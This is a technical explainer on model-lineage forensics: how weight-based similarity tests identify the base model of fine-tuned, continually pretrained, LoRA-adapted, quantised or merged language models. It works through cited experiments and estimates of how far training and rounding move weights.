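Zhang and Goldstein made artificial updates of known size by adding random noise to the embeddings of two models. They tested the noisy models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

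| Size of noise relative to weights (*r*) | Cosine with original embeddings | Qwen3 0.6B, exam score | Llama 3.2 3B, exam score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.316 | 25.7% | 24.9% |

The measured cosines agree with the formula to three decimal places. Random noise is almost exactly at right angles to the weights, but a real update need not be. If the angle between update and base is φ, the cosine becomes (1 + *r* cos φ)/√(1 + 2*r* cos φ + *r*²). With *r* = 1, an angle of 120 degrees gives a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.71 for a right angle. Updates accumulate in a weight chain. If they are all at right angles to each other and to the base, their squared lengths add up, so two updates with *r* = 0.1 combine into one with *r* = 0.14.

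The learning rate and the number of steps give a rough estimate of how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Most developers train language models with Adam, which normally moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. If a fine-tuning run takes 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight that always moves in the same direction travels 0.01, and one that moves back and forth at random ends up about √1,000 × 0.00001, or 0.0003, from where it began. For a typical weight size of 0.02, *r* is then between 0.016 and 0.5, and the cosine is between 0.9999 and 0.89.

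Suppose continued pretraining takes 100,000 steps at ten times that learning rate. Random back-and-forth movement alone would shift each weight by about 0.03, which makes *r* about 1.6 and the cosine about 0.53. This somewhat overstates the movement, because real runs lower the learning rate as they go. But many runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Shrinking alone does not change the cosine, but it makes the inherited part shorter relative to what training adds.

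Noise with *r* = 1 ruined both models in the table. Training can move the weights just as far and improve the model, because each step's direction is chosen for its effect on the predictions. A suspect model that works well may therefore have a much lower cosine with its base than the noise experiment suggests.

### Changes that leave the outputs alone

The size of the update is only part of the explanation. Zhang and Goldstein also argue that training barely changes certain features of the weights, however long it runs.

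Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Someone could, for example, treat the numbers in the residual stream as the coordinates of a point, rotate the axes, and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it so that the outputs stay the same. The error on the training text would stay the same too, so its slope in the direction of that rotation is zero. In symbols, let the coordinates α describe the changes that leave the function alone and let β describe all the others. Then

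∂Loss/∂α = 0.

Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the slope, so α keeps its initial value while β changes. A descendant should still have its base's orientation, whereas an independent model's orientation should be random. MDIR tests for this difference.

A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this works and when it fails. Suppose the error is (*x*² + *y*²)/2, so rotating the point (*x*, *y*) around the origin doesn't change the error. At (3, 4) the slopes are 3 and 4. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the weights to (2.4, 3.2), which is in the same direction from the origin. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slopes, which makes the two weights' first steps equally long. With a learning rate of 1, Adam moves the weights from (3, 4) to (2, 3), and their direction turns from 53 degrees to 56.

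The argument is therefore exact only for algorithms that treat rotated weights in the same way as the originals, such as plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Adam and its variant AdamW, which most language-model developers use, do not. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge this but expect training to follow the slope closely enough, since these algorithms are designed to lower the error.

The argument is approximate for two other reasons. First, most current models multiply each position of the residual stream by a learned scaling factor before passing it to a layer. Zeng and colleagues show in the AWM paper that rotations generally can't be carried through this step, although reorderings and sign changes can. The factors usually all start at 1, when rotating is harmless, but they become unequal during training, and then the slope along a rotation is no longer exactly zero. Second,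 even when the slope is zero at every point, many small steps can add up to a rotation that none of them contains, much as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space without ever driving sideways.

The evidence is therefore experimental, and the best of it is probably Zhang and Goldstein's controlled comparison, in which MDIR matched models that had the same random seed but different training data. The models shared only their random starting weights, and their common orientation was still there at the end of training.

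The order of the hidden units doesn't depend on this argument. Reordering is a discrete change, and no gradual path from one order to another leaves the outputs unchanged throughout. To swap two hidden units, training would have to move each one's weights all the way to the other's original values.

### From chat models to trillions of tokens

On the centred residual score, Thakur and Khoury got 0.995 for Llama 2 7B and its official chat version, and 0.996 for Vicuna, a chat model that outside researchers fine-tuned from Llama 2 on users' conversations. Both scores are far above the 0.336 for Code Llama, which had much more additional training, on a large body of code.

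This score compares products of two matrices, so it should fall faster than the weight cosine. If the updates to both matrices were random and had the same relative size *r*, the cosine between the products would be 1/(1 + *r*²), the square of the weight cosine. By that formula, a score of 0.995 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.07, and 0.336 to an *r* of about 1.4. Real updates aren't random, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that Code Llama's update may be larger in norm than the weights it started from.

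The task used for further training also matters. In an experiment on very small networks, Thakur and Khoury compared descendants that continued training on the original task with others trained on a different one. They grouped continued training on the same task with other light changes, and scores in that group averaged 0.99, with a minimum of 0.97. Networks that switched tasks averaged 0.94, with a minimum of 0.84. The highest score for an unrelated network was 0.20.

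The broadest evidence on continued pretraining comes from Zeng and colleagues, who applied AWM and HuRef to ten pairs of models. They report each result in standard deviations from the average for independent pairs. The table shows these results converted back into similarity scores, using the paper's averages for independent pairs and assuming that the least altered descendants in the paper score 1.

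| Descendant | Base | Further training (tokens) | AWM | HuRef |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 7B | 500 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CodeGemma 2B | Gemma 2B | 500 billion | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 520 billion | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Code Llama Python 7B | Llama 2 7B | 620 billion | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 700 billion | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 70B | 520 billion | 0.68 | 0.10 |
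| Code Llama Python 70B | Llama 2 70B | 620 billion | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | 700 billion | 0.52 | 0.05 or less |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 trillion | 0.50 | 0.05 or less |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.38 | 0.05 or less |

The highest score for a pair of unrelated models was 0.015 with AWM and 0.12 with HuRef. AWM therefore identifies all ten descendants by a wide margin, even after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. HuRef misses the five lowest-scoring descendants because at least one unrelated pair scored higher.

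The number of further training tokens is only a rough guide to how much evidence remains. CodeGemma 7B and Code Llama 70B had almost the same amount of further training, yet their HuRef scores are 0.89 and 0.10. Llemma, a mathematics model trained from Code Llama, which was itself trained from Llama 2, has about the same AWM score as Code Llama despite the extra stage of training. The learning rate probably matters at least as much as the number of tokens, but Zeng and colleagues did not vary it separately.

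Llemma is also the hardest case among the fine-tunes that Zhu and colleagues tested. They estimate that it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, slightly more than Zeng and colleagues estimate and 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. Row matching against Llama 2 still gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, as did a version of the test that matches the hidden units' activations. Both tests gave the same results for Code Llama.

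MDIR also works on very large models that have been trained further. It matched DeepSeek-V3.1 with its predecessor and detected no significant relation between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a large model from another Chinese developer.

### Why a test can weaken while another still works

The same pair of models can have a HuRef score of 0.21 and a p-value too small for a computer to store, because the similarity score measures how much of the base is left, while the p-value measures how easily chance could produce the resemblance. When a test compares millions of weights, even a small remainder can be very unlikely to arise by chance.

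Row matching is a good example. Each row of Llama 2 7B's matrix *U* has 4,096 entries, so the cosine between two unrelated rows has a standard deviation of about 1/64, or 0.016. A hidden unit has one correct match in the descendant and 11,007 incorrect ones. If the rows behave like random vectors, the highest cosine among the incorrect matches will typically be about 0.06. Row matching identifies the correct match whenever its cosine is higher than that, which by the formula above is possible even if the update is ten times as long as the original row.

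The test can work even when it matches most units incorrectly. Suppose further training had scrambled a layer so badly that the test matched only 5% of the units to their true partners and paired the rest at random. Spearman's correlation would be about 0.05, five standard deviations above zero. Combining 32 such layers by Fisher's method would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

HuRef has a weaker signal and a higher background score for unrelated models. Its score depends on products of four matrices, because the embeddings appear on both sides of the weights. If random updates reduced each matrix's cosine similarity to its original to 0.7, the cosine similarity between the products would be about 0.7⁴, or 0.24. That would be good evidence if unrelated models always scored near zero, but Llama 2 7B and the independent model MPT 7B score 0.12. AWM compares the query matrices and the key matrices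 separately and averages the results, so their losses of similarity do not multiply.

Plain weight cosine is harder to judge. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, it detected 60% of the continued-pretraining pairs and 50% of the ordinary fine-tunes. The ordinary fine-tunes had far less training, so the amount of training can't be the main reason for the misses. Differences in how the matrices lined up, or in which ones the comparison included, seem more likely. A low weight cosine for a model that should be a light fine-tune is therefore a reason to look at each matrix separately before concluding anything.

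### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model generate answers and trains it to make the highly rated ones more likely. This can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it hardly changed the weights in Zeng and colleagues' ten examples. The AWM scores, converted in the same way as before, were all above 0.999, and the HuRef scores were all above 0.998. Ordinary fine-tunes in the same study scored as low as 0.966 on AWM.

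Five of the ten descendants came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. The list also contains a mistake, because it pairs a descendant that has 1.5 billion weights with a base that has 7 billion, and reinforcement learning does not change a model's size. But the other pairs all give the same result, probably because these runs take fairly few steps with low learning rates.

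If two models differ only by reinforcement learning, their score should therefore be very high. A middling score suggests another change as well, such as continued pretraining or a merge.

### New vocabularies

Developers sometimes add tokens for another language or replace the tokeniser. This changes the embedding matrix, which AWM, MDIR and HuRef rely on. The centred residual signature and row matching on the weights do not use the embeddings, so a new vocabulary affects them only through any further training that comes with it.

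Zeng and colleagues repeated their tests of AWM with different numbers of tokens shared by the two vocabularies and found that only about 100 were needed. This makes sense because AWM uses the shared tokens to pair up the positions of the residual stream. With 100 shared tokens, each position has a list of 100 numbers, and the cosine between two unrelated lists is typically about 0.1. Even the best of 4,096 wrong matches would rarely exceed 0.5, whereas the right match in a lightly trained descendant is close to 1.

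Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5 0.5B with a matrix of zeros for a different tokeniser. They then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens and compared the new embeddings with the original ones at intervals. The model's residual stream has 896 dimensions.

| Tokens of training | Positions matched correctly | MDIR's p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.64 billion | 110 | not significant |
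| 3.28 billion | 828 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ |
| 4.82 billion | 896 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ |
| 12.05 billion | 896 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ |

The new embeddings came to resemble the old ones, although they started with none of the old values. All the other weights came from the base model, so each layer still used particular kinds of information from particular positions in its input vectors. The new embeddings had to put the same information in the same positions to be useful to those layers.

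The p-value in the first row of the table understates the evidence. A random pairing would put about one of the 896 positions in its correct place, so 110 correct matches are practically impossible by chance. MDIR's formula corrects for every possible reordering of the positions, and that correction is large enough to hide the signal. If nobody has reordered the suspect model's residual stream, counting the positions that stay in place would have revealed the relation earlier.

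### LoRA and low-rank differences

LoRA leaves a pattern that ordinary training does not. Take a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns. Call LoRA's two thin matrices *B*, with *m* rows and *k* columns, and *A*, with *k* rows and *n* columns. The number *k* is often something like 8 or 16. Merging the adapter (the trained add-on) into the model means replacing *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

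Subtracting the base gives *W*′ − *W* = *BA*. Every column of *BA* is a weighted sum of the *k* columns of *B*, so the difference has a rank of at most *k*. (Most software also multiplies *BA* by a constant, which doesn't affect this limit.) The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns one can pick from it so that none is a weighted sum of the others picked. With *k* = 1, for example, *B* might be the column (1, 2) and *A* the row (3, −1). Their product has the columns (3, 6) and (−1, −2), which are both multiples of *B*, so its rank is 1.

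A low-rank difference between two models' weight matrices is very unlikely to arise by accident. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is 8, then 65,472 numbers (8 × (2 × 4,096 − 8)) are enough to determine them all. The difference between two independent models would almost certainly have the full rank of 4,096.

To look for the pattern, a tester subtracts the matrices and computes the singular value decomposition of the difference. The decomposition splits the difference into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. After a merged LoRA of rank 8, the eight largest pieces should account for nearly all of the squared length of the difference. In a random matrix of the same shape, the eight largest would account for less than 1%.

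The remaining singular values will not be exactly zero, because software rounds the merged weights when it stores them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the rounding error for a weight of about 0.02 is typically about 0.00003. Errors of that size across the whole matrix produce singular values of up to about 0.004. If *BA* is 1% as long as *W* and its eight pieces are equally large, each has a singular value of about 0.3, so the drop after the eighth should be obvious. A much weaker adapter could be indistinguishable from rounding error, and a very light fine-tune can look like the effect of quantisation for a similar reason.

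A low-rank weight difference is stronger evidence than a high cosine because it identifies the specific checkpoint the adapter was trained on. Suppose someone trains a LoRA adapter on the chat version of a model and merges it. The merged model may have a cosine above 0.99 with both the chat version and the original base. But only subtracting the chat version leaves a low-rank difference, because subtracting the base also leaves all the changes from chat fine-tuning. Developers also often apply LoRA to only some of a model's matrices. The others should then be identical to those of the checkpoint the adapter was trained on, which is some of the clearest evidence of origin.

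A low-rank difference between two models can also arise in other ways. Two models that each merged a rank-8 adapter into the same base differ by a matrix of rank at most 16, so a low rank may mean that they are siblings. Editing the weights directly can also produce a low-rank change. The rank cannot show which model came first, because *W* − *W*′ and *W*′ − *W* have the same rank. A full-rank difference does not rule out LoRA either, because later fine-tuning or quantisation would hide the low-rank pattern.

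The general tests should easily detect a merged LoRA, and the little direct evidence agrees. Thakur and Khoury trained rank-8 adapters for one pass through the training text and merged them into three language models with about 30 million weights each. The average centred residual score was 0.998 and the lowest was 0.996. Training all the weights for one pass gave 0.980. Three tiny models are limited evidence, and rank 8 is a larger share of their 384 residual-stream positions than it would be of 4,096. The experiment also used the same learning rate for both kinds of training, whereas a developer might use a much higher one for LoRA.

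LoRA can disturb the most prominent parts of a weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular value decompositions of matrices before and after training. This decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that measures its size and two directions called singular vectors. After LoRA, they found new singular vectors with large singular values that were nearly at right angles to all of the base model's singular vectors. They called these "intruder dimensions" and did not find them after training all the weights.

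An adapter can give the merged matrix a leading singular vector that resembles none of the base's. The adapter has only a few directions to work with, so it may put a lot of weight on each. If one of these directions is an even mixture of 100 of the base's minor singular vectors, its cosine with each of them is only 0.1. If its weight is large enough, it becomes one of the merged matrix's leading singular vectors.

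Intruder dimensions could mislead a test that compares only the leading singular vectors of two models. However, the merged matrix is still the base matrix *W* plus a low-rank matrix, so subtracting *W* still reveals the low-rank matrix. Intruder dimensions might help to show that a developer used LoRA, but a tester needs the base model to recognise them, and a tester who has the base model can check more directly by computing the rank of the difference.

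### Adapters that come without a base

Many developers publish only *A* and *B*, and users download the base separately. The published file contains none of the base's weights, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a candidate base by weight cosine, row matching or any of the other tests, which need two complete models.

The shapes of *A* and *B* give the dimensions of the matrices they attach to, and the tensor names in the file usually give the number of layers. Together these may still rule out most model families. The accompanying settings normally name a base model, but that is the publisher's claim, not evidence from the weights. If the name is wrong, the settings can't show which of several checkpoints with the same shape was the base.

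A tester can attach the adapter to each candidate base and measure how well it performs the adapter's intended task. The adapter should improve performance on the base it was trained with. Its directions would have no particular meaning in an unrelated model of the same shape, so it would probably act more like noise there. This behavioural test may not separate close relatives, because an adapter trained on a base model will often work on the chat version too, since most of the weights are nearly the same.

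A tester can compare two adapters by their products *BA*, but not by their separate factors, because replacing *B* with *BR* and *A* with *R*⁻¹*A*, for any invertible *k* by *k* matrix *R*, can change both factors but leaves the product the same. A close match between the products would suggest that one adapter came from the other or that they share an earlier version. It would not identify the base model, because both adapters could have been trained on a checkpoint that neither publisher has named.

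## Quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a small set of permitted values. Down to about 4 bits per weight, the rounding error is small enough that most tests still easily match the quantised copy to its parent. The file format often causes more trouble than the rounding, because it can store the weights in a different order or pack them in a way a tool cannot read.

### Rounding with a scale for each block

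A simple quantiser divides each matrix into blocks, finds the largest absolute weight in each block and spaces the permitted values evenly between minus and plus that size. One 4-bit version uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 as codes. For a block with the weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.070 and −0.044, the scale is 0.070/7 = 0.01, and the file stores this scale and the rounded codes 3, −1, 7 and −4. Multiplying the codes by the scale, which is called dequantising, gives 0.03, −0.01, 0.07 and −0.04. The cosine similarity between these and the original weights is 0.999.

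A single large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole block. Suppose the weights in a row have a standard deviation of σ, except for one weight of 10σ. If the whole row shares one scale, the step is 10σ/7, or about 1.4σ, and about half the row rounds to zero. Smaller blocks limit this effect to fewer weights but require storing more scales. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) gives the total storage as 4.156 bits per weight for groups of 128 weights, against 4.01 for one scale per row.

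### How much the rounding lowers the cosine

Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the grid runs from −3σ to 3σ. With *b* bits, the grid has 2^*b* values spaced Δ = 6σ/(2^*b* − 1) apart. The rounding error is at most Δ/2 in either direction, and if all errors in that range are equally likely, the average squared error is Δ²/12. The length of the error vector relative to the weight vector is then *r* = Δ/(σ√12). If the error is also unrelated to the weight being rounded, the error vector is at right angles to the weight vector, and the cosine is 1/√(1 + *r*²) as before.

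| Bits | Step (Δ) | Error relative to weights (*r*) | Cosine with the parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.024σ | 0.7% | 0.99998 |
| 6 | 0.095σ | 2.7% | 0.9996 |
| 4 | 0.4σ | 12% | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.86σ | 25% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2σ | 58% | 0.87 |

The assumption that errors are evenly spread holds well in practice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, rounded the weights of Qwen2.5 0.5B and plotted where each weight fell within its rounding step. The positions were close to evenly spread at 3, 4 and 8 bits, but not at 2.

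The table also assumes that no weights lie outside the grid. About 0.3% of normally distributed weights are beyond 3σ, and clipping them to the ends of the grid lowers the 8-bit cosine to about 0.9998. At 8 bits, clipping lowers the cosine much more than rounding does, but at 4 bits it makes almost no difference. Formats that set the scale by the largest weight in each block avoid clipping.

At 2 bits, the result depends heavily on where the quantiser puts its values. Xu and colleagues allow only three (−1, 0 and 1 times the scale) and set the scale by the largest weight in each row, which makes the step about 4σ. About 95% of the weights are smaller than 2σ in magnitude and become zero. The error for each of these is the whole weight, so the error now depends on the weight. The formula would give a cosine of 0.65, but a direct calculation for normally distributed weights gives 0.51. With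 a better choice of scale, three values can give a cosine of 0.90.

Even 0.51 is far above the scores of independent models. An extreme quantiser that kept only the sign of each weight would still leave a cosine of about 0.80 with the parent. Row matching should still work at that level, since in Llama 2 7B it needs only a cosine above about 0.06.

Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, are more elaborate than plain rounding. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes GPTQ as choosing rounded weights to limit the increase in the model's error, and AWQ as adjusting its scales according to the model's activations on sample text. GPTQ may round a weight away from its nearest permitted value to compensate for errors elsewhere, so I expect its cosine to be a little lower than the table suggests.

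### What the tests measure on real copies

Bin Adil and Aamir tested a copy of Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Their tool measured a cosine of 0.998 between the copy and its 16-bit parent, higher than the 0.993 in the table. Q4_K_M uses smaller blocks, of 32 weights each, which typically span only about 4σ instead of 6σ. That alone would raise the calculated cosine to about 0.997. The format also stores some matrices at 6 bits, and the 4.4 GB file averages nearly 5 bits per weight.

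Other tests are more indirect. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses two. The "Trace" score correlates the overall sizes of two models' weight matrices, layer by layer. "Subspace alignment" compares the directions of the top 256 singular vectors in each matrix. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the largest singular values of each gate matrix are spread, averages the results into eight numbers per model, and takes the squared correlation between the two models' lists.

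| Test | Model | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy | Highest unrelated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight cosine | Mistral 7B | not reported | 0.998 | 0.003 (one model) |
| Centred residual score | Small GPT-2-style models | 0.999 | not tested | 0.004 |
| Trace | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.62 |
| Gate-matrix spectrum | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.229 |
| Subspace alignment | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.947 | 0.357 | not reported |

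The centred residual scores come from Thakur and Khoury, whose 6-bit copies also scored 0.999. They had no 4-bit copies of language models, but they quantised much smaller networks to as few as 16 levels (4 bits). Those copies, like the other lightly changed networks, all scored at least 0.97.

Subspace alignment is the exception. It drops to 0.357 even though the weights have hardly changed, because singular vectors are very sensitive to noise when their singular values are close together. For example, if both zeros in the matrix (1, 0; 0, 0.99), written row by row, are changed to 0.01, the leading singular vector turns by 32 degrees, although the cosine between the two matrices is 0.99995. In a large matrix, the 256th singular value is usually very close to the 257th, so a little noise can replace one of the top 256 directions with another.

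The score is also designed to find the worst case. For each matrix it averages only the three least-aligned of the 256 directions, and for each type of matrix only the three least-aligned layers. Scores for the matrices around the hidden units fell most, from 0.91–0.94 at 8 bits to 0.05–0.12 at 4 bits, while those for the key and value matrices hardly changed. An ordinary fine-tune can also score low, as Qwen3 4B and its instruction-tuned version did at 0.208. Chen and colleagues use the score to compare models already known to share a base, and a low value should not count as evidence of independence.

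The gate-matrix results are also odd, because the 8-bit copy scored lower than the 4-bit copy even though rounding noise is about 17 times smaller at 8 bits. He and colleagues don't explain this, and rounding alone seems unlikely to account for it. The margin is also narrower than the table suggests. In a larger set of pairs, with a slightly different setting, a threshold of 0.9 wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated pairs.

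Fingerprints based on a model's outputs vary in how well they survive quantisation. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares attention patterns, reports scores close to 1 for most 4-bit and 8-bit GPTQ copies in four model families. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) studies which token a model predicts after a repeated one. Its score fell to 0.0098 at 4 bits with one scale per row, and using one scale per group of 128 weights raised it only to 0.18. The original Pythia 410M predicted the same token again for only eight tokens, and the 4-bit copy did so for none of those eight. One version of the fingerprint still agreed with the original at 3,463 of 3,471 positions despite this loss.

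### Getting the weights out of the file

Before running the weight tests, a tester has to recover ordinary numbers from the file by unpacking the codes, multiplying them by their scales and adding any offsets, and then put the rows and columns back in the parent's order. Comparing the stored codes directly with the parent's weights would ignore the different scales and could give a meaningless score.

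For Llama-style models, the program that converts weights to GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses, reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. In an attention head with 128 rows, it interleaves the two halves, so the new order is 0, 64, 1, 65 and so on. Only the first and last rows stay in place, so the cosine similarity for the query and key matrices should drop to roughly 0.02. If these matrices look unrelated while all the others score 0.99, the tester should suspect the converter before suspecting deliberate disguise. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reverses the reordering automatically.

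The same tool cannot yet read 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ files. These formats typically pack eight 4-bit codes into each 32-bit integer, so the stored matrix has a different shape from the parent's. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on a GPTQ copy, it gave no verdict but still ranked the true parent first, using the parts it could read. The packed weights still hold the evidence, so a tester can unpack them with the library that normally runs the model and then compare them as usual.

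AWQ needs one more correction because it can multiply some columns of a matrix by a constant before rounding and divide the preceding scaling factors by the same constant. This leaves the model's calculation unchanged apart from rounding, but doubling half the columns would lower the matrix's cosine similarity with the base's to about 0.95. The tester can find the constants by comparing the suspect's scaling factors with the base's, and then undo the multiplication.

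### A quantised copy or a light fine-tune?

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool correctly identified Llama 2 7B as the parent of Nous-Hermes, but classified this light fine-tune as a quantised copy. The two models had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, above the tool's 0.999 threshold for a copy, and were stored in different 16-bit formats. The tool therefore treated the small differences between them as an effect of converting one format to the other.

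A 4-bit copy can be mistaken for a fine-tune. If the weights of two models have a cosine similarity of 0.998, the difference between them has a norm about 6% that of the weights, and it could equally come from rounding or ordinary fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore labels a 4-bit copy a fine-tune and notes that it may be a quantised copy.

The parent is still easy to identify among unrelated candidates, because they all score near zero. Close relatives are harder to tell apart, but it is often possible. Suppose a chat model differs from its base by 2% of the weights' length, and quantising it adds a rounding error of 6.3% that is unrelated to that difference. The quantised copy then has a cosine similarity of 0.9980 with the chat model and 0.9978 with the base. Across billions of weights, chance variation should be much smaller than that gap, so the closer candidate is probably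 the parent.

A tester can tell rounding from training by counting the different values in each block of weights. A dequantised 4-bit block contains at most 16, even when stored as 16-bit numbers, while a fine-tuned block normally has many more. If the model was quantised by plain rounding, the tester can also quantise the candidate parent in the same way and compare the codes, which should be identical for an exact copy.

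Comparing codes can detect a light fine-tune even after it has been quantised. In the model that Xu and colleagues use for training, a small change moves a weight across a rounding boundary with a probability equal to the change divided by the step. If fine-tuning changes weights by an average of 0.016σ and the step is 0.4σ, about 4% of the codes will differ from the quantised base's. Two unrelated models would differ in nearly 90% of their codes. The comparison works only if both copies were quantised with the same method and scales, and GPTQ's codes also depend on the sample text its user chose.

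### Two or three bits, and training with rounding

Rounding to 3 bits or fewer often damages a model's performance long before it makes the parent unidentifiable. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) found that Qwen3 was almost unharmed at 8 bits but lost most of its advantages at 3 bits. The damage also varies between models. The same 3-bit AWQ setting raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3 8B. The relative rounding noise should be similar in both, so poor performance does not mean that the weights no longer resemble the parent's.

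Developers who want a good model at 2 or 3 bits therefore often train it with the rounding in place, which is called quantisation-aware training. The training program keeps full-precision "shadow weights". At each step it rounds them, measures the rounded model's error, and uses that error to adjust the shadow weights. The developer normally releases only the rounded version. *ParetoQ* (2025) reports that models trained this way perform about equally well at 3 bits, at 2 bits and with each weight limited to three values, and often better than 4-bit models.

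Xu and colleagues found that rounding Qwen2.5 0.5B's weights to three permitted values, without further training, raised its loss on test text from 2.99 to 16.75. That is worse than the 11.9 it would get by giving every token the same probability. After 8,000 training steps, the rounded model's loss had fallen to 5.92, but the loss of the shadow weights had risen from 2.99 to 26.68, so they no longer worked as a full-precision model. Training had therefore changed the shadow weights enough to affect how they performed, but loss does not measure how far they moved.

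The released weights thus differ from the parent's through both training and rounding. If the training update is half as long as the base and at right angles to it, the cosine between the trained and base weights is 0.89. Rounding to 2 bits on the grid in the table would multiply that by about 0.87, which leaves 0.78. This is an estimate, and a long training run could push the cosine much lower, as continued pretraining does. The starting point may also be a quantised copy. *Unifying Block-wise PTQ and Distillation-based QAT for Progressive Quantization* (2025) trained 2-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B both from the original weights and from a 4-bit copy. Starting from the 4-bit copy adds another model to the weight chain.

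A low-bit model may not have a parent, however. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) distinguishes methods that approximate a pretrained model from those that use low-bit weights during pretraining. *Continual Quantization-Aware Pre-Training* (2025) studies a mixture, in which pretraining begins at 16-bit precision and later restricts each weight to three values. If the first phase started from a fresh initialisation, the 16-bit ancestor is only an earlier checkpoint of the same run, and the developer may never have published it.

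## Merging

A merged model combines the weights of several parents, usually without further training, so its ancestry runs through each of them. Most merges combine fine-tunes of a single base model. Tests on the weights easily identify the base model's family, but identifying the particular fine-tunes is much harder and requires a candidate list that includes them.

### Merges as weighted sums

The simplest method, linear averaging, multiplies each parent's weights by a fixed share and adds the results. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, a weight that is 0.020 in one parent and 0.030 in the other becomes 0.023.

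Task arithmetic adds the parents' updates to the base instead. With a base θ₀, fine-tunes θᵢ and shares λᵢ, the merged model is

θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀) = (1 − Σ λᵢ)θ₀ + Σ λᵢθᵢ.

*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) derives the right-hand side, which is again a weighted sum of complete models. The weights, including the base's, always add up to 1. If two fine-tunes each have a weight of 0.8, the base has a weight of −0.6, so a negative weight is not necessarily a mistake.

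Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between them and *t* the mixing ratio, the merged model is

[sin((1 − *t*)Ω)/sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(*t*Ω)/sin Ω] θ₂.

For two parents with a cosine of 0.99, Ω is about 8 degrees, and *t* = 0.3 gives weights of 0.701 and 0.301. For fine-tunes of one base, slerp is therefore almost the same as linear averaging.

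DARE randomly sets some entries of each update to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps 60% of the entries and divides them by 0.6. The expected result is the same as with task arithmetic, but the random selection adds noise with a norm about 0.82 times that of the update.

TIES drops the smallest entries of each update. Then, at each position, it picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the entries that have that sign. If three updates have the entries 0.003, 0.002 and −0.001 at one position, TIES gives 0.0025, while a plain average gives 0.0013.

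Bin Adil and Aamir treat both DARE and TIES as linear on average, which is right for DARE but only roughly right for TIES. If TIES averages two unrelated, normally distributed updates of equal size without dropping any entries, the weighted sum that best fits the result has a coefficient of about 0.66 for each parent, instead of 0.5, and −0.32 for the base. Coefficients recovered from a TIES merge may therefore differ systematically from those used to make it.

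The parents' shares can also vary within a merged model. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a method that sets a separate mixing ratio for each weight matrix. Each matrix is still a weighted sum of the parents' matrices.

### Why the family is easier to identify than the parents

Suppose someone averages two unrelated models, *a* and *b*, whose weight vectors are equally long. Independent weights are nearly at right angles, so the average has length ‖*a*‖/√2 and its dot product with *a* is ‖*a*‖²/2. Its cosine with each parent is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71. If *a* has a share *w* instead of one half, the cosine with *a* is

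*w*/√(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²),

which is only 0.11 for a share of 0.1. Such merges are rare in practice, because averaging hidden units that do different things usually ruins the model. A cosine of 0.71 more often indicates a descendant whose update is as long as its base.

Suppose someone merges two fine-tunes of the same base model in equal parts. Each fine-tune's update is a tenth as long as the base's weight vector, and both updates are at right angles to that vector and to each other.

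| Model compared with the merge | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| The base | 0.9975 |
| Either parent | 0.9975 |
| A third fine-tune of the same base, not used in the merge | 0.9926 |

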